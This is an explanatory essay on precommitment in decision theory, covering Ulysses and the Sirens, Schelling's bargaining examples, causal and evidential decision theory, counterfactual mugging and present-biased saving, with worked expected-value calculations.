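# Precommitment in decision theory: binding oneself in advance and the bet it involves

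## What precommitment is

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what will happen or what others will do. Precommitment, one of its topics, is an act or resolve by which an agent fixes its later choice before it knows the relevant facts. The usual illustration comes from Book 12 of the *Odyssey*. Ulysses must sail past the Sirens, whose singing draws sailors to their deaths. On the advice of the goddess Circe, he has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, so that he can hear the song but cannot go to it. He also orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs to be released.

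The ropes are a commitment device, the means of binding. Other examples are a locked savings account and a contract with a penalty clause. The order to the crew is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation one might observe (if he sits quietly, row on; if he begs, tighten). Whether the ropes were a good idea depends partly on when one judges them. Ex ante, before Ulysses knows how the voyage will go, he needs them to hear the song and live. Ex post, once he knows, they may have saved him, or they may have kept him from swimming after the ship struck a rock. The shipwreck is a losing case, an outcome in which the commitment leaves the agent worse off than if it had stayed free. Because losing cases exist, every precommitment under uncertainty is a bet.

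In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) says he likes to ask his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The Ulysses pleading at the mast is also their captain, and he has heard the song while they have not. Precommitment lets a person's earlier judgement override a later one, which is often made with more information.

### Ropes, penalties and resolve

The most direct way to bind oneself is to remove the option. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), gives the examples of a time lock on a bank vault and a numbered traffic ticket that nobody can erase. If a police officer writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver, the driver's threats can no longer make him withdraw the ticket. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, admits to taking his own salary in twelve monthly payments instead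 of nine, although he could have used the interest.

Putting a temptation out of reach is the most reliable method, because nobody can then give in to it. Its usual weakness is that it depends on another person. The ropes hold Ulysses only as long as his crew obey his first order and ignore his later ones. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, makes the same point about a drinker who hands his car keys to a friend. Whether the drinker stays off the road at midnight depends on the friend's judgement, which he no longer controls. The online essay *Precommitments* goes further, saying that people can never bind themselves absolutely, whatever means they use.

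A penalty leaves the option open but makes it expensive. In Schelling's example, a man values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he is telling the truth when he tells the seller that he will not go above $16,000.

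This works only while the penalty outweighs the temptation and somebody is ready to collect it. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party collects nothing. Schelling's remedy is to bet with many people, so that bringing them all into the negotiation is too expensive. Most everyday penalties are vaguer. A person who announces a New Year's resolution risks a little reputation if they break it. Signing a contract adds legal and financial costs, which is why *Precommitments* ranks the contract as the strongest commitment available in ordinary society.

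Resolving to do something changes nothing outside the agent. In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) retells the Ulysses story in a modern setting. Ulysses is walking home from the office, where Penelope has dinner waiting, and his route passes a bar called the Sirens, where his friends will call him in. He could take another street, or he could just decide to go home. Verbeek draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of plans to argue that the decision itself affects what is rational for Ulysses to do. On this account, people plan ahead because they have limited time and attention. A plan rules out some options and is not readily reconsidered unless new information turns up. Ulysses can still walk into the bar, but doing so would be irrational given his plan.

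The social theorist Jon Elster does not believe that this can work. In his view, preferring the bar is the same as choosing it when it is available, so only a cause outside the will can keep Ulysses out. Scott Shapiro offered a compromise, arguing that a genuine decision itself removes the option. Verbeek seems right to reply that deciding would then always prevent weakness of will, since nobody could fail to do what he had truly decided to do.

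How far an agent can trust a resolve depends on what threatens it. A resolve works poorly against weakness of will because it relies on the faculty the agent expects to fail, and Verbeek concedes that a decision alone is unlikely to get a weak-willed Ulysses past the door. It is more likely to work when the agent will still be thinking clearly but will see the options differently, and it requires no setup. Andreou suggests in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* that if rational agents can be resolute, penalties and locked doors may be a needlessly roundabout substitute, useful mainly to people whose resolve is irrationally weak.

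### Two reasons for binding

An agent may bind itself because its later self will want something different, or because someone else will act on what they expect the agent to do. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, calls the first nonstrategic precommitment and the second strategic precommitment.

The two purposes require different things of a device. Ulysses' ropes would hold him just as well if the Sirens knew nothing about them, but the house buyer's bet is useless unless the seller learns of it. Schelling calls such a commitment a needless surrender of flexibility when the other side cannot see and understand it. The ropes must also hold every time the Sirens sing, whereas a successful threat never has to be carried out, so someone may sensibly bind himself to an act he would hate to perform, such as calling a costly strike over a few cents an hour.

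Some observers can forecast what an agent will do from its character, without any announcement. *Pre-Commitment*, a wiki entry on the rationality forum LessWrong, therefore distinguishes formal from effective precommitment. Formal precommitment consists of visible steps, such as handing over a deposit. Effective precommitment is the idea that, in a deterministic world, an agent is already committed to whatever it will do. A predictor (a party that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast) will reward either kind if it can detect the commitment.

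### Strotz, Schelling and Elster

Strotz explained why a rational person might pay to lose options. He imagined someone at date $\tau$ who ranks plans of consumption $C$ over a period of length $T$ by

$$\Phi_\tau=\int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\,u[C(t),t]\,dt$$

where $u$ is the satisfaction felt at time $t$ and $\lambda$ is a weight that depends only on how far $t$ lies from today. As today moves forward, the whole weighting curve slides along with it. Strotz showed that the plan which is best today will in general still be best tomorrow only if $\lambda(t)=k^t$, which means that the person discounts all future dates at one constant rate. Someone who does so gives 1957 the same weight relative to 1958 whether he is deciding in 1956 or in 1957. With any other curve the relative weights shift as the dates approach, and he overturns his own plan although he has learned nothing new.

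A person who expects to abandon his plan can precommit, or he can do what Strotz called consistent planning, which is to choose the best plan among those he will follow. Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people do not bind themselves more often. His answer was that people are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, so they are also willing to pay to keep their options open. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, later complained that neither he nor his successors had dealt directly with self-control.

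Schelling came to the subject from negotiation. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school from reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding work of game theory, rather than the book itself. Five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations then gave him examples. He extended the idea of binding oneself to include its effect on another party, writing that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

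The same holds for cooperation. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges, alongside the right to sue. Although nobody wants to be sued, a lender will advance money only to a borrower it can take to court, so Schelling concludes that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". The right looks like a liability once a suit comes, but the corporation needed it beforehand to do business at all. In Schelling's contrasting case, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner. Both would gain if the prisoner could bind himself not to inform, but neither can find a way to make such a promise binding.

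Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made Ulysses the symbol of precommitment and placed the idea within a general theory of imperfect rationality. His Ulysses knows he is weak and does indirectly what a fully rational person would do directly. Elster also proposed a strict definition. As Verbeek reports it, an agent commits itself when an earlier act removes some of the options it would otherwise have had later, and when that act is easier than holding out unaided. Elster also required the act to set off some causal process in the external world, so merely resolving to do something does not count. Later usage is often looser, and both LessWrong and *Precommitments* count deciding in advance as a form of precommitment.

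### A small decision tree

Verbeek's bar example can be drawn as a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events in the order they occur. The numbers are invented and measure how good each ending is in Ulysses' view at the office.

```
At the office
|-- back street ------------------------- home, a little late: 9
|-- usual street
    |-- friends not there (chance 0.4) -- home: 10
    |-- friends call out (chance 0.6)
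        |-- walk on --------------------- home: 10
        |-- go in ----------------------- bar: 2
```

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The back street is worth 9 to Ulysses. If he is sure that he would walk on, the usual street is worth 10 and is the better choice. If he knows that he would go in, the usual street is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, and he does better to bind himself by taking the back street.

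He now rates the bar at 2 and home at 10, but he will go in because at the door he will rate the bar at 12 and home still at 10. This is called dynamic inconsistency, which means that an agent prefers one later action when it plans and another when the time comes. Shefrin (2025) also applies the term to people who plan which risks they will take tomorrow and then change their minds as events unfold. A change of mind would not be dynamically inconsistent if it were an ordinary response to news, such as a call from Penelope to say that dinner was burnt.

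Expecting one's preferences to change is not by itself a good reason to bind oneself. Verbeek describes an eleven-year-old, Mark, who finds girls repellent and has noticed that slightly older boys do not. Mark expects to change in the same way, but he has no reason to swear off girls now, because he has no grounds for thinking that his sixteen-year-old self will be wrong about what is good for him. Ulysses does have grounds to distrust his judgement at the door of the bar. On this account, the answer to Pelc's question depends on which judgement is more likely to be mistaken, not on which came first.

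Expected value also depends on which probabilities one uses, and two theories differ on this. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act expected to cause the best results. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best evidence of good results. They agree in the tree above, because what Ulysses does at the door neither affects whether his friends are there nor is evidence of it.

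In another version of the case, his tastes stay steady and a predictor, Penelope, replaces the friends. One quick beer is worth 1 to him and would not spoil his evening. Penelope cooks a dinner worth 10, but only if she predicts at five o'clock that he will come straight home, and her predictions are right 95 per cent of the time. He reaches the bar at six.

According to CDT, he should go in, because dinner is either already on the stove or not. If $p$ is the probability that it is, walking on is worth $10p$ and going in is worth $10p+1$. According to EDT, he should walk on, because doing so is strong evidence that dinner is waiting. Walking on is then worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, and going in is worth 0.05 × 10 + 1 = 1.5.

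Suppose that before five, while still at the office, Ulysses can take the back street home and let Penelope know that he has. She then cooks, and he ends with 9, the value of the dinner minus the disutility of the detour. If he follows CDT, he should take the back street, because otherwise he will stop for the beer, she will probably foresee it, and he can expect only 1.5. If he follows EDT, he expects 9.5 without any device. In a comment on *Precommitments*, its author writes that CDT is "basically unable to precommit at all". That is a fair description of bare resolve, which a CDT agent abandons when the time comes to act, but a CDT agent will use a device whenever binding himself causes a better outcome.

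The example has the structure of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it foresaw that the agent would take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000. According to LessWrong's summary of the dispute, people who take both boxes typically grant that precommitting before the prediction would have secured the million, but hold that it is too late afterwards. Those who take one box tend to think they can still get the million by leaving the $1,000. One systematic way to defend taking one box is updateless choice, which means acting on the policy that looked best before any evidence came in.

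### When binding gains nothing

When neither reason for binding applies, there is no case for it. *Ulysses Revisited*, the opening chapter of Elster's later book on the subject, starts from this ordinary situation, in which people prefer to have more money, more jobs to choose from and more potential marriage partners.

The argument is short. Let $A$ be the set of acts open to a free agent, $S$ the smaller set that binding would leave, and $u(a,s)$ the value of act $a$ when the agent's information is $s$. In each situation the free agent picks the best act in $A$. Everything in $S$ is also in $A$, so the bound agent can at most equal it, and the same holds on average:

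$$E\Big[\max_{a\in S}u(a,s)\Big]\le E\Big[\max_{a\in A}u(a,s)\Big]$$

Binding is strictly worse than not binding if there is any real chance that the best act will be one the agent has given up. A penalty is no better, since it can only reduce the agent's payoff. Strotz likewise concluded that precommitment is never attractive to a person who discounts at a constant rate, even under certainty. In the first tree, a Ulysses whose tastes stay the same gets 10 by taking the usual street and 9 by taking the back one.

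The inequality holds only if the later agent chooses by the same $u$ as the earlier one, a condition that dynamic inconsistency violates. The situations and their values must also be the same whether or not the agent is bound. The house seller violates this second condition because he lowers his price when he learns of the bet. Andreou discusses the general worry that commitment must be redundant if one prefers the act anyway and irrational if one does not. The worry is sound for an agent that meets both conditions.

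A further assumption is that thinking takes no effort. *Precommitments* compares two women who object to factory farming because buying its products funds it, but who see nothing wrong with eating them. Mary judges every meal on its merits, so in a restaurant she needs to know who supplies the meat, how they treat their animals and whether her order will affect the next delivery. Jane refuses all animal products, so she needs to know only whether a dish contains any. The essay judges Jane better off, partly because each exception Mary allows makes the next one easier, which is another case of dynamic inconsistency. But Jane's rule would save effort even if neither woman's values ever changed. Its drawback is that she turns down the rest of a friend's steak when he offers it, even if eating it would send no money to any farm.

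## The bet a precommitment contains

An agent that has a reason to bind itself must still work out whether a given commitment is worth making. Let $G$ be how much better off the commitment leaves it in the favourable outcome, $L$ how much worse off in the losing case, and $p$ the probability of the favourable outcome. Committing has a higher expected value than staying free when

$$pG>(1-p)L$$

Solving for $p$ gives the break-even probability, at which the two are equally good:

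$$p^*=\frac{L}{G+L}$$

How likely the favourable outcome must be to justify a precommitment depends only on the ratio of gain to loss. If the gain and loss are equal, the favourable outcome has to be more likely than not. If the gain is nine times the loss, any chance above 10 per cent is enough.

$G$ and $L$ are differences between the agent's payoff when bound and what its payoff would have been if free, so the agent has to forecast what it would do if free. When Ulysses walks home, taking the back street to avoid the bar lowers his payoff by 1 if his friends are not there, because he gets home a little late. If they are there, it raises his payoff by 7, because he would otherwise go in and end up with 2 instead of 9. His break-even chance of meeting them is therefore 1/(7+1), or 12.5 per cent, well below the actual chance of 60 per cent. If he would walk past them anyway, the detour would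 gain him nothing, so no probability of meeting them could justify it.

Doctors use the same formula. Pauker and Kassirer asked how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as $1/(1+B/H)$, where $B$ is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and $H$ is the net harm of treating one who does not. That equals $H/(B+H)$, with treatment as the commitment and the healthy patient as the losing case. The paper also adds a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease, so two patients with the same odds can reasonably choose differently. $G$ and $L$ depend on the agent's values in the same way. The sums of money in the examples below stand in for whatever the agent cares about.

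Commitment devices usually cost something as well. If the agent pays $c$ for the device whatever happens, the break-even probability rises to

$$p^*=\frac{L+c}{G+L}$$

If the back street had a toll, and Ulysses minded paying it as much as a loss of 0.6, his break-even probability would rise from 12.5 to 20 per cent. If the device costs more than the gain $G$, he should not buy it even if he is certain of the favourable outcome.

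### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a LessWrong post, describes a case in which the gain and the loss depend on a single coin toss. Omega, a predictor that never lies or errs, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails.

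Suppose the agent hears about this before the toss. If it makes no commitment, it will keep its $100 on tails, Omega will foresee this and pay nothing on heads, and the agent will end with $0 either way. If it binds itself to pay on tails, its expected gain is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. The commitment breaks even when the chance of heads is 100/10,100, or just under 1 per cent, so it would be worth making even if the coin landed heads only once in fifty tosses.

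Nesov's device is a contract with a third party, under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if Omega asks for the $100 and the agent refuses. If the coin lands tails, paying Omega is then cheaper than refusing, so a sensible agent never forfeits anything. With a fair coin, the agent could pay up to $4,950 in fees for such a contract without expecting to lose money. If a lawyer charged $200 to draw it up, the chance of heads needed to break even would rise to about 3 per cent.

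Finding out about the game in time is harder. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which proposes a decision theory under which agents would not need such devices, objects that precommitment takes foresight and planning and can use up resources. The objection is strong when an agent has to prepare for many situations that will probably never arise. If the $200 contract had to be in place years ahead, the agent should sign it only if its chance of ever meeting Omega was above 200/4,950, or about 4 per cent. In Nesov's version, the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, when it is too late for a contract. Whether the agent should pay at that point is disputed, but the answer does not affect the value of committing beforehand.

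The coin need not be truly random. A commenter on Nesov's post points out that only the odds the agent assigns matter, so Omega could ask for the money now because of a toss it will make in a thousand years. The coin could even be an unknown digit of pi, although it is then harder to say which beliefs the agent should commit from. Another reader replies that Omega must not use its foreknowledge to decide when to play. Otherwise, it could play only when it foresaw tails and collect $100 from every committed agent. But even if Omega always plays when the result is tails, committing is still worthwhile as long as it also plays more than 1% of the time when the result is heads.

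Nor does Omega have to be infallible. Suppose that its forecast is right with probability *a*, whether the agent would pay or refuse. On heads, a committed agent gets the $10,000 with probability *a*, and an agent that would refuse gets it by mistake with probability 1 − *a*. The expected advantage of committing, in dollars, is

$$\tfrac12\,(2a-1)\times 10{,}000-\tfrac12\times 100$$

This is positive when *a* is above 50.5 per cent. At 90 per cent accuracy, committing is worth $3,950. At 50 per cent it loses $50, because the agent pays on tails and is no more likely than a refuser to win on heads. Accuracy matters here only because it leads the predictor to reward those who would pay more often than those who would not. A predictor that expected everyone to pay would be right about every committed agent, but it would reward refusers just as often, so nobody would have a reason to commit.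 With a fair coin and these stakes, committing is worthwhile only if a committed agent's chance of the reward on heads is more than one percentage point higher than a refuser's.

Nesov stipulates that the agent will never see Omega again, which makes the bet feel worse than it is. In 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a repeated version devised by Josh von Korff, then a physics student at Berkeley. Each day a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god, and the god gives a gold coin to anyone who would have given a beggar a penny. If the coin is worth a thousand pennies, a traveller who gives comes out ahead on average as long as more than one meeting in 1,001 is with a god. Travellers who give would soon be visibly richer than those who do not.

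The same happens if an agent plays Nesov's game a hundred times. A committed agent loses money overall only if all hundred tosses land tails, because a single heads wins more than the $9,900 lost on ninety-nine tails. In a single game, its chance of losing is one half. The expected value per toss is $4,950 either way, so somebody who refuses the single bet needs a reason other than expected value, such as not being able to afford a $100 loss.

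### The one-bit program

A sceptical reader reduced the problem to two programming exercises. In each, the agent submits a program that prints 0 or 1, and nothing happens if it prints 0. In the first exercise, printing 1 loses $100. In the second, printing 1 brings an equal chance of gaining $10,000 and of losing $100. The right answer is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The sceptic concluded that someone who writes the program after seeing tails faces the first exercise, someone who writes it before the toss faces the second, and there is no reason why one program should suit both.

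This account of what committing is worth is correct, and it makes the problem much less mysterious. Printing 1 means accepting a gamble worth $4,950. A single bit is enough because the agent has a choice only on tails, when it is asked to pay and either does or doesn't. If the coin lands heads, Omega can still run the program as though the coin had landed tails and check the output.

The agent would do best with a program that printed 1 when Omega was only checking and 0 when the $100 was at stake. It cannot write one, because the program receives the same input on both occasions and so prints the same thing. Waiting for the toss does not help either, because the agent can put anything it could write after seeing tails into an "if tails" clause beforehand. That includes the program that keeps the $100, which has an expected value of zero before the toss.

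### A being that rewards refusers

Below Nesov's post, a reader called Caspian replied with *The counterfactual anti-mugging*. In it, a being called No-mega, as trustworthy as Omega, works out what the agent would have done if Omega had asked for $100, without asking the agent any questions. No-mega pays $10,000 to an agent that would have refused and nothing to an agent that would have paid. Caspian then imagines a magic box marked with a number *p*. No-mega comes out with probability *p*, and otherwise Omega comes out and plays the original game. The agent may commit before opening the box.

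| What happens | Probability | Agent bound to pay | Agent that would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega comes out, heads | (1 − *p*)/2 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Omega comes out, tails | (1 − *p*)/2 | −$100 | $0 |
| No-mega comes out | *p* | $0 | $10,000 |

Committing to pay is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*), and being a refuser is worth $10,000 × *p*. Committing is therefore better only if *p* is below 4,950/14,950, or about 33 per cent. (One reply in the thread gives 9/29, about 31 per cent, because it makes the payment a tenth of the prize instead of a hundredth.) If the two beings are equally likely, the committed agent can expect $2,475 and the refuser $5,000.

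The same break-even rule applies to the uncertainty about which being the agent will meet. The commitment gains $4,950 on average if the agent meets Omega and loses $10,000 if it meets No-mega, so it is worth making only if the chance of meeting Omega is above 67 per cent. An agent that considered only the coin would find the commitment worth making even at a 1 per cent chance of heads, because it would overlook the larger bet on which being it will meet.

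Nesov answers that the agent should commit to paying $100 only in the exact situation he described, not to anyone who asks. This would protect the agent against ordinary beggars but not against No-mega, which bases its reward on that very situation. A better answer is that No-mega is an arbitrary invention, and a third being that pays $10,000 to anyone who would have paid Omega is just as easy to imagine. If that being is exactly as likely as No-mega, their effects cancel out, and committing is better as long as there is any chance of meeting Omega.

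The cancelling argument matters more as the imagined prizes grow. If No-mega paid $1 million, a chance of about 0.5 per cent of meeting it would make the commitment a mistake, and an agent that worried about every such being could never commit to anything. But the argument works only when the agent has no evidence either way. An agent that knows No-mega is nearby should use the actual probability of meeting it in the calculation.

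Caspian expected to meet neither being but could not rule out meeting fallible human versions of both, which are common. A bank lends to people it expects to repay, and an extortionist leaves alone people he expects not to pay. Whether being a reliable payer is an advantage depends on how many there are of each and how well they can tell who will pay.

### Staying free is also a bet

Caspian concluded that he would not precommit either way for the time being. This is also a bet, because Omega and No-mega respond to what he would do, whether or not he has made a commitment about it. If he would refuse, he gives up Omega's money and stands to get No-mega's. For any commitment, staying free is the other side of the same bet. Compared with committing, it gains $L$ with probability $1-p$ and loses $G$ with probability $p$. In Nesov's game, the agent that stays free stakes $10,000 to win $100 on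 the toss of a fair coin.

Not binding oneself can also be disastrous. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) discusses cases, devised by the philosophers Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, in which agents who follow standard decision theory but cannot bind themselves make a series of choices that ruins them. The three philosophers hold that this does not count against the theory, since the agents are ruined only because they cannot bind themselves. Meacham thinks we should reject that defence. On either view, the agents would have done better with a commitment device.

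Staying free is also a bet, as the objection says, but an agent that stays free can change its bet later. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes binding as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan and no longer decides on the basis of what it knows and wants at the time. That is a real loss if the agent is likely to learn something useful in the meantime.

Suppose that Ulysses can phone the bar before he leaves the office to ask whether his friends are there, and that the nuisance of calling subtracts 0.2 from the value of his evening. Taking the back street without calling is worth 9. If he calls, he takes the back street when they are there (0.6 × 9) and the usual street when they are not (0.4 × 10), which is worth 9.4, or 9.2 after subtracting the nuisance. He should therefore call, even though taking the back street without calling was already a good bet.

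More generally, suppose that finding out for certain before having to commit reduces the agent's payoff by $k$. Finding out is better than staying free if $p$ is above $k/G$, and better than committing at once if $p$ is below $1-k/L$. For Ulysses, these limits are about 3 per cent and 80 per cent. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives similar limits for doctors who can order a test, taking account of the test's reliability and risks. They should neither test nor treat if the disease is unlikely enough, treat without testing if it is likely enough, and test first in between.

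This advice assumes that the agent can look without changing what it will find, which isn't true in Nesov's game. An agent that plans to wait for the toss and then do whatever seems best will keep its $100 on tails, and Omega will have taken that into account when deciding whether to pay it on heads.

Binding can also change the odds. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent sees whether the second box contains the million before deciding whether to take the visible $1,000 too. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. Agents that follow CDT or EDT take everything they can see, so they nearly always find the box empty and leave with $1,000. If asked before the prediction, both kinds would agree to bind themselves to leave the $1,000 if the box is full.

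If the probability of a full box were fixed, that commitment could never pay. It costs $1,000 if the box is full and makes no difference if it is empty, so $G$ is zero. But the commitment raises the chance of a full box from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, and with it the agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to about $990,000. When a commitment changes the probabilities in this way, the agent has to work out the expected values of being bound and being free separately, each with its own probabilities, and compare them. Here the commitment is worth making even if the predictor is right only slightly more than half the time (50.03 per cent).

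The free agent does worse here because it can react to new information. *Functional Decision Theory* notes that an EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the box was full. With the blindfold on, it takes only that box, because doing so is good evidence that the million is there. Without it, the agent would take both boxes even if it saw the million, and the predictor will usually have foreseen this and left the box empty.

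Sometimes the odds also affect the size of the gain and the loss. In a card game from *Embedded Agency* (2019), Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who can predict how she plays, then states his honest probability that the card is high, and Alice loses the square of that probability in dollars. If the card is low, she would like to show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, so she will lose a dollar on every high card and 50 cents on average. If she visibly commits never to show a card, Bob always says one half and she always loses 25 cents. *Embedded Agency* treats this game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging, with the low card in the place of tails.

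The commitment saves Alice 75 cents on a high card and costs her 25 cents on a low one. She does better by committing whatever the mixture, as long as the pack contains both kinds of card. Applying the simple formula to these amounts would wrongly imply that she should commit only if more than a quarter of the cards were high, because Bob's answer changes with the pack. If one card in ten were high, he would say 10 per cent and Alice would lose 1 cent every time, compared with an average of 10 cents if she showed her low cards.

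Djulbegovic and colleagues found a related fault in the medical formula, which is valid only if the value of each outcome stays the same whatever the probability of disease. Doctors diagnose a recurrent blood clot by finding the new clot, the event that treatment is supposed to prevent, so the clot enters the calculation twice. They recommend assuming that the patient has the underlying condition and asking whether the risk of another clot is high enough to justify the drug. The threshold is the harm of treatment divided by the fraction of clots it prevents. In an invented example, a drug prevents 80 per cent of clots and its harms are as bad as a 2 per cent risk of a clot. It is worth taking if the untreated risk is above 2.5 per cent.

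### Bad bets and bets that lost

A commitment can turn out badly without having been a mistake. One reader of Nesov's post compares it to a lottery with a hundred tickets at $100 each and a single prize of $10,000. Ninety-eight tickets have already lost when the seller comes to your house. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one of the last two for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Another reader would pay him, because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it.

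This is clearly right about the purchase. It is less clear that you owe Omega the money for the same reason. Other readers point out that Bob is a friend whose favours you want to encourage, and that nobody has said whether he would have handed over a winning ticket only if you would have repaid him for a losing one.

The reverse error is to call a bet good because one would have liked to win it. Suppose a coin lands heads, and Omega says it would have given you $10,000 had it not foreseen that you would refuse to pay $100 on tails. You would wish you were the sort of person who pays, and some readers take this as an argument for becoming one. But a reply in the thread swaps the sums, so that Omega would have given you $100 had it not foreseen that you would refuse to pay $10,000. You would still wish you were the sort who pays, because you would be $100 richer. With a fair coin, however,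 committing to pay has an expected loss of $4,950, and is justified only if the chance of heads is above 99 per cent. The commitment becomes attractive if, as another reader suggests, Omega asks for the $10,000 only once in a billion times. You would have the same wish in all these cases, so it cannot show which bets are good.

The fact that one would have accepted a bet also does not show that it was a good one. In another variant, Omega tells you that a quirk in your brain would have led you to stake $100 against $46.32 on a fair coin, and that you lost. The expected loss was $26.84. One reader declined to pay because he cared about the right answer to a sum, not what a faulty calculator would have displayed. His refusal seems correct. An agent can be disposed to make bad bets, and a commitment is a good bet if the odds and stakes favoured it, given what the agent had reason to believe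 at the time.

Losing can still be evidence that the odds were worse than they looked. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that the game is honest, and otherwise expects a cheat who always reports tails. Committing is worthwhile as long as the agent is at least 2 per cent sure of honesty. One report of tails lowers its confidence from 90 to 82 per cent, so it should put the loss down to bad luck and commit again if offered another game. After nine reports of tails in a row, its confidence is 1.7 per cent, so it should turn down the tenth game.

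## Binding against one's own later choices

A saver who locks her money away is betting on why she will later want it. She gains if she would otherwise have spent the money on a temptation, and loses if she turns out to need it. Suppose she is saving for school fees, and having the money when they fall due is worth 130 to her. Until then, she will leave it alone unless one of two things happens. There is a 60 per cent chance that friends will propose a feast, which she would pay for if she could, even though it would be worth only 100 to her. In that case, the lock gains her 30. There is also a small chance of a hospital bill, which would make the money worth 330 to her immediately, so she would lose 200 by having it locked away.

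If the chance of a hospital bill is 5 per cent, the lock is worth 0.6 × 30 − 0.05 × 200 = 8. If the chance is 10 per cent, the lock loses 2. Locking and not locking are equally good at 9 per cent. By the break-even rule, the lock avoids a loss only if at least 87 per cent of the occasions on which it makes a difference are temptations.

Whether the lock is a good bet also depends on how often she would give in without it. If she would turn down half the feasts anyway, the expected gain from blocking them falls from 18 to 9, and a 5 per cent chance of a hospital bill is enough to make the lock a bad bet. She can ask her neighbours how often people fall ill, but predicting how often she would give in requires self-knowledge.

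### Present bias

One of the most widely used models of the inconsistency that Strotz described adds a single number to constant discounting:

$$U_t=u_t+\beta\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\delta^k u_{t+k}$$

Here $u_t$ is satisfaction in period $t$, $T$ is the last period, $\delta$ is the ordinary discount for each period of delay, and $\beta$ is an extra discount on all future periods. A person has present bias if $\beta$ is below 1, the value at which the extra discount has no effect.

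Let the saver's $\beta$ be 0.7 and, for simplicity, her $\delta$ be 1. A month ahead, the feast and the school fees are both in the future, so $\beta$ reduces them by the same factor and she prefers the fees by 130 to 100. On the evening of the feast, only the fees are in the future. They count for 0.7 × 130 = 91 against the feast's 100, so she now prefers the feast. In an emergency she compares 330 with 91 and pays the hospital, which she would also have wanted a month ahead.

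Counting the feast as a mistake means judging it by the planner's preferences. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, does this by convention. He measures welfare as the person sees it before either period of consumption arrives, so that neither period gets special weight. Someone who thought the planner too austere would put the gain from the lock below 30, or deny that there was any gain.

### How much to lock up

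The saver need not lock up all her money or none of it. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, worked out which ways of dividing money between now and later a planner should leave open to a present-biased later self. When the time comes, the saver learns how urgent her need is, a number $\theta$ that multiplies the satisfaction from spending now. If $c$ is what she spends now and $k$ is what she keeps, the two selves want to maximise different things:

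$$\text{later self: }\ \theta U(c)+\beta W(k)\qquad\text{planner: }\ E[\theta U(c)+W(k)]$$

If an outsider could verify $\theta$, a contract could set the right amount to spend for every need. But only the saver knows $\theta$, so any contract that lets them spend more when the need is real also lets them overspend when it isn't.

A minimum-savings rule requires her to save at least a certain amount and lets her do as she likes with the rest. It helps because a person with need $\theta$ and bias $\beta$ spends exactly as an unbiased person with need $\theta/\beta$ would. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.7 and the most urgent need possible is 1.5. Anyone whose need is above 1.05 then spends as though it were above 1.5, which no real need could justify. Letting these people choose different amounts serves no purpose, so the planner should hold them all to the same amount. Amador and colleagues prove that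 the best minimum also restricts some people whose needs are below this cutoff.

Suppose the saver has 100 to divide, her need is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending. The best minimum for her to keep is about 46. With a need of 1, she would keep 41 if free to choose, while the planner would want her to keep 50. With a need of 1.5, she would keep 32 and the planner would want 40, but the rule makes her keep 46. She then keeps about 6 too much, a slightly smaller error than the 8 too little she would have kept if free. A rare and much more urgent need, like the hospital bill, would make the same rule harmful.

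A simple minimum is the best possible arrangement if and only if

$$G(\theta)=F(\theta)+(1-\beta)\,\theta f(\theta)$$

never falls as $\theta$ rises towards the need at which the minimum starts to bind. $F(\theta)$ is the probability of a need no greater than $\theta$, and $f$ is the density of needs. In effect, needs must not become rarer too abruptly as they become more urgent. With $\beta$ at 0.7, a need that is 1 per cent greater can be at most about 4.3 per cent less common. The milder the bias, the easier the condition is to meet.

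If the condition fails, the planner can do better by letting savers withdraw a little or a lot but nothing in between. Some savers who would have chosen an amount in between then spend less, and others spend more. If the density falls steeply enough, enough of them spend less to make the change worthwhile.

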